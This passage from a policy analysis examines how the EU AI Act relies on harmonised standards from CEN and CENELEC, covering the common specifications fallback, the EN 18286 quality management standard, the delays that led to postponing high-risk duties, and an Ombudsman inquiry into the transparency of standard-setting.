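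CEN and CENELEC would also have benefited either way. Greater reliance on standards could have brought them new requests and sales, as well as money from the Commission, which helps to pay for European standards work. When CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard, their national members do not lose the sale, because they sell the European version.

Management system standards can be especially valuable, because companies pay for audits as well as for the text. Nearly 900,000 ISO 9001 certificates were valid worldwide in 2019. Some national standards bodies, including AFNOR in France and BSI in Britain, own certification businesses. Recommendation 7.8 and the Road Map's interest in an AI management system standard could therefore bring some members income from certificates too.

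Some of the group's advice went against its members' immediate interests. The group called a voluntary label premature, even though it would have created demand for standards covering almost every kind of AI. It also admitted that much of the research was missing, although it asked for funding in the same recommendations. These parts of the response are more credible than its general enthusiasm for standards, which any standards body would have shared.

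## Did the AI Act follow the response on standards, and has it worked?

The AI Act gives standards more legal force than any of the response's 34 recommendations explicitly asked for. The Act uses the same mechanism as EU toy safety law, and lets the Commission write technical rules itself if the standards are not produced. But in August 2026, when most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start, the *Official Journal* did not yet list any harmonised standards for the Act, and the EU had just postponed those duties.

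### How the Act uses standards

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk system itself, on subjects such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to run a quality management system. That means having written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents, with clear responsibilities for staff.

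The presumption of conformity in Article 40 extends, as in toy law, only to what a standard covers, so a standard on data quality gives no presumption about cybersecurity. Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models, but the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The Commission refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

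Article 43 determines who does the conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not it follows a standard. But the provider of a biometric system, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd, may do its own assessment only if it fully applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering the requirements for the system. Otherwise an outside body must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

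A similar rule applies to products. Suppose a toy car uses high-risk AI to stop before it hits a child. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, the maker can check the car in-house only if it follows the toy standards and applies standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Until those AI standards exist, the car would have to go to a notified body.

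Standards matter least for recruitment software, where they only reduce legal doubt, and most for face recognition, where they can remove the outside check on one of the most intrusive uses the Act covers. Removing the check is reasonable if the standard contains a precise test that anyone could repeat, but much harder to defend if the standard lets the company decide which error rate is good enough.

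### Influence or coincidence?

CEN and CENELEC said in 2021 that they had developed the response and the Road Map "in coordination with the European Commission". In April 2021, on the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* introduced JTC 21 as a group of experts who would carry out the recommendations in both documents.

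This is good evidence that the response shaped the committee, but weak evidence that it shaped the law. If officials discussed their plans with the Focus Group, the response may partly reflect what the Commission already intended.

The simplest explanation for Article 40 is that the EU kept to its usual approach. It had regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission noted in 2026, and the White Paper had already cited the New Legislative Framework in a footnote. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment drew on SC 42's examples of AI uses but did not credit the response for this approach.

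Risk management and quality management look like more promising signs of influence. The White Paper's list of requirements had no heading for either, while recommendation 7.8 named standards on risk assessment and the Road Map anticipated a management system standard for AI. The Act has an article on each subject. But Article 17, on quality management, was evidently based on the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which also requires a quality management system. Both lists of what the system must contain begin with "a strategy for regulatory compliance, including compliance with conformity assessment procedures".

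The evidence of influence would be better if the Commission had made a choice it was unlikely to make without the group's advice. The response's clearest proposal of this kind was to regulate the behaviour of software, whatever technique it uses, but the Commission rejected it. On standards, the response probably encouraged officials to do what they were already planning.

### The Commission's substitute for standards

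Article 41 of the bill also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which the standards bodies did not want. These are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider who doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The 2021 version of this power was broad. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, explains that the Commission could have used it where no harmonised standards existed, where it considered them insufficient, or where it saw a need to address particular safety or fundamental rights concerns. The Commission wanted the power because a law that relies on private bodies for its details needs a fallback in case their work is late or inadequate.

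CEN and CENELEC objected to common specifications in a 2021 position paper on the bill. They had an obvious interest, because every specification written by officials is a standard that their members cannot write or sell. There is also a fair argument for their position, since a European standard goes through public comment and a vote in more than thirty countries, while the Commission can adopt common specifications after consulting a much smaller group.

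Lawmakers kept the Commission's power to adopt common specifications but narrowed it. The Commission can use it only if it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the *Official Journal* and none expected there within a reasonable time. This moved Article 41 towards what the standards bodies wanted, but the change was not specific to AI, since the EU put similar conditions into its 2023 machinery regulation.

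By August 2025 CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, which met the first condition for the Commission to adopt common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to do so "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

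That restraint is understandable, because the officials would have faced the same technical problems as JTC 21 with fewer experts. But it also means that the fallback did not work the first time it was needed.

### One standard from start to finish

Quality management is the only subject on which the whole process is complete. It is also a fair test of the Focus Group's preference for international standards, because a candidate already existed. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard that the Road Map had said CEN and CENELEC should follow.

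The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the European draft, that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act. The Commission later cited "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of each management system.

A company might sell software for supervising online exams that sometimes accuses honest students of cheating, more often when the student has a tic or a poor camera. Its customers are the universities, not the students. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess how its software affects individuals and society, so it can't simply ignore the students. But the company sets its own objectives and its own criteria for which risks to accept. Under the AI Act, the purpose of a quality management system is to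 ensure the company meets legal requirements that protect the students, even where those requirements conflict with its own objectives.

JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for it. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the *Official Journal*.

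EN 18286 has a narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says that the standard "changes everything". The presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, so a provider who follows the standard has a recognised way to show that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the standard also deals with risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the exam company would still have to show by other means that its software is accurate enough and that its training data are suitable. No authority has had to apply the presumption yet, because the duty in Article 17 does not start until December 2027.

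Process standards like those the group proposed in 7.8 may have little use beyond Article 17. The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and one criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company or its competence.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission sent its first standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act and extended the deadline to August, which the standards bodies also missed. In *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, the Commission asks for detailed specifications for Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17, which cover almost everything the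 Act requires of a high-risk system.

The early request gave JTC 21 a head start, but the committee spent the first year writing standards for a law that was still changing. Some of the drafts also had problems. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the European Commission reported that the main difficulties were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

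The Focus Group's 2020 warning that standards need prior research explains part of the delay, because the Commission's checklist requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". Drafting by consensus was also slow, even where the subject was familiar. EN 18286, the quality management standard, was about 15 months late against the original deadline, although it needed little new science and could draw on decades of experience with ISO 9001 and medical devices.

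In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the standards. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its vote at the public comment stage could be published without a separate final vote. These measures save months but remove some of the checks that the standards bodies cite when they defend their process.

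*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for 24 more months and greater use of existing industry practice. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support were available, or on a final date if they were not. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

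The European Parliament and Council named the delayed standards among the reasons for the postponement in the amending law, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. Standards are voluntary, so a provider could legally have complied in August 2026 without any, but lawmakers accepted that companies could not reasonably be left to work out the requirements alone.

Fixed dates prevent anyone from delaying the law further by delaying a standard, but they also mean the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready. According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was the only standard available in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Even if they arrive during 2027, a company that needs a year to redesign its product will have little time to use them.

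The 2026 amendments let a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, under the conditions in that law, count as meeting those of the AI Act too. In the same amendments, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These should build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

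### Who decides what is fair?

The other main criticism of the Act's reliance on standards, besides delay, is that private bodies end up deciding questions about fundamental rights. The delay may be resolved with time, but this criticism would apply even if JTC 21 had finished early.

The Act leaves many details unspecified. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that may lead to illegal discrimination, but doesn't specify how to measure bias. Different measures can conflict, as they did for the tax office and its self-employed clients. If a standard specifies one measure, following that standard becomes the easiest way for every company in the EU to comply.

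EDRi proposed putting more detail in the Act itself, so that elected lawmakers would settle the political questions. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) saw an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance, which is a smaller role than Article 40 gives them.

CEN and CENELEC reply that their process is open and based on consensus. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations have a recognised role in the work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. Standards are also voluntary, and a company that follows one must still comply with discrimination law.

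It is hard to establish how balanced the committee is. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, though "independents" is a loose category and it is unclear who pays them. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

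Seats alone don't guarantee participation, because attending meetings for years costs money. The EU pays the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, from machinery to AI. The environmental coalition ECOS gets €833,000, but according to the Commission it mostly observes the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

The complaint also rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about defective building stone in Ireland, the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them. In 2024, it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give two non-profit groups access to the harmonised standards they had requested, most of them on toy safety. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, the public should know who drafts them. It wanted the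 Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

The European Commission replied that a standard is only a draft until its reference appears in the *Official Journal* and it becomes part of EU law, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a coherent reading of the judgments, but it gives the public access only after the committee has chosen its measure of bias. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally at that point, but an ordinary citizen can't.

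The Commission's stronger argument is that it supervises the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and it checks each standard before publishing the reference. But it also says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard matches the law. For a requirement like "appropriate" accuracy, officials have little in the law to check the standard against.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review before approval was meaningful, but she made several suggestions for greater openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance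 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public two days later.

An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC. But it helps fund them and writes the requests they work from, so it could attach conditions to the funding and the requests. It could also change the underlying rules. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of European standard-setting, which gives critics of the current process a chance to seek binding transparency duties.
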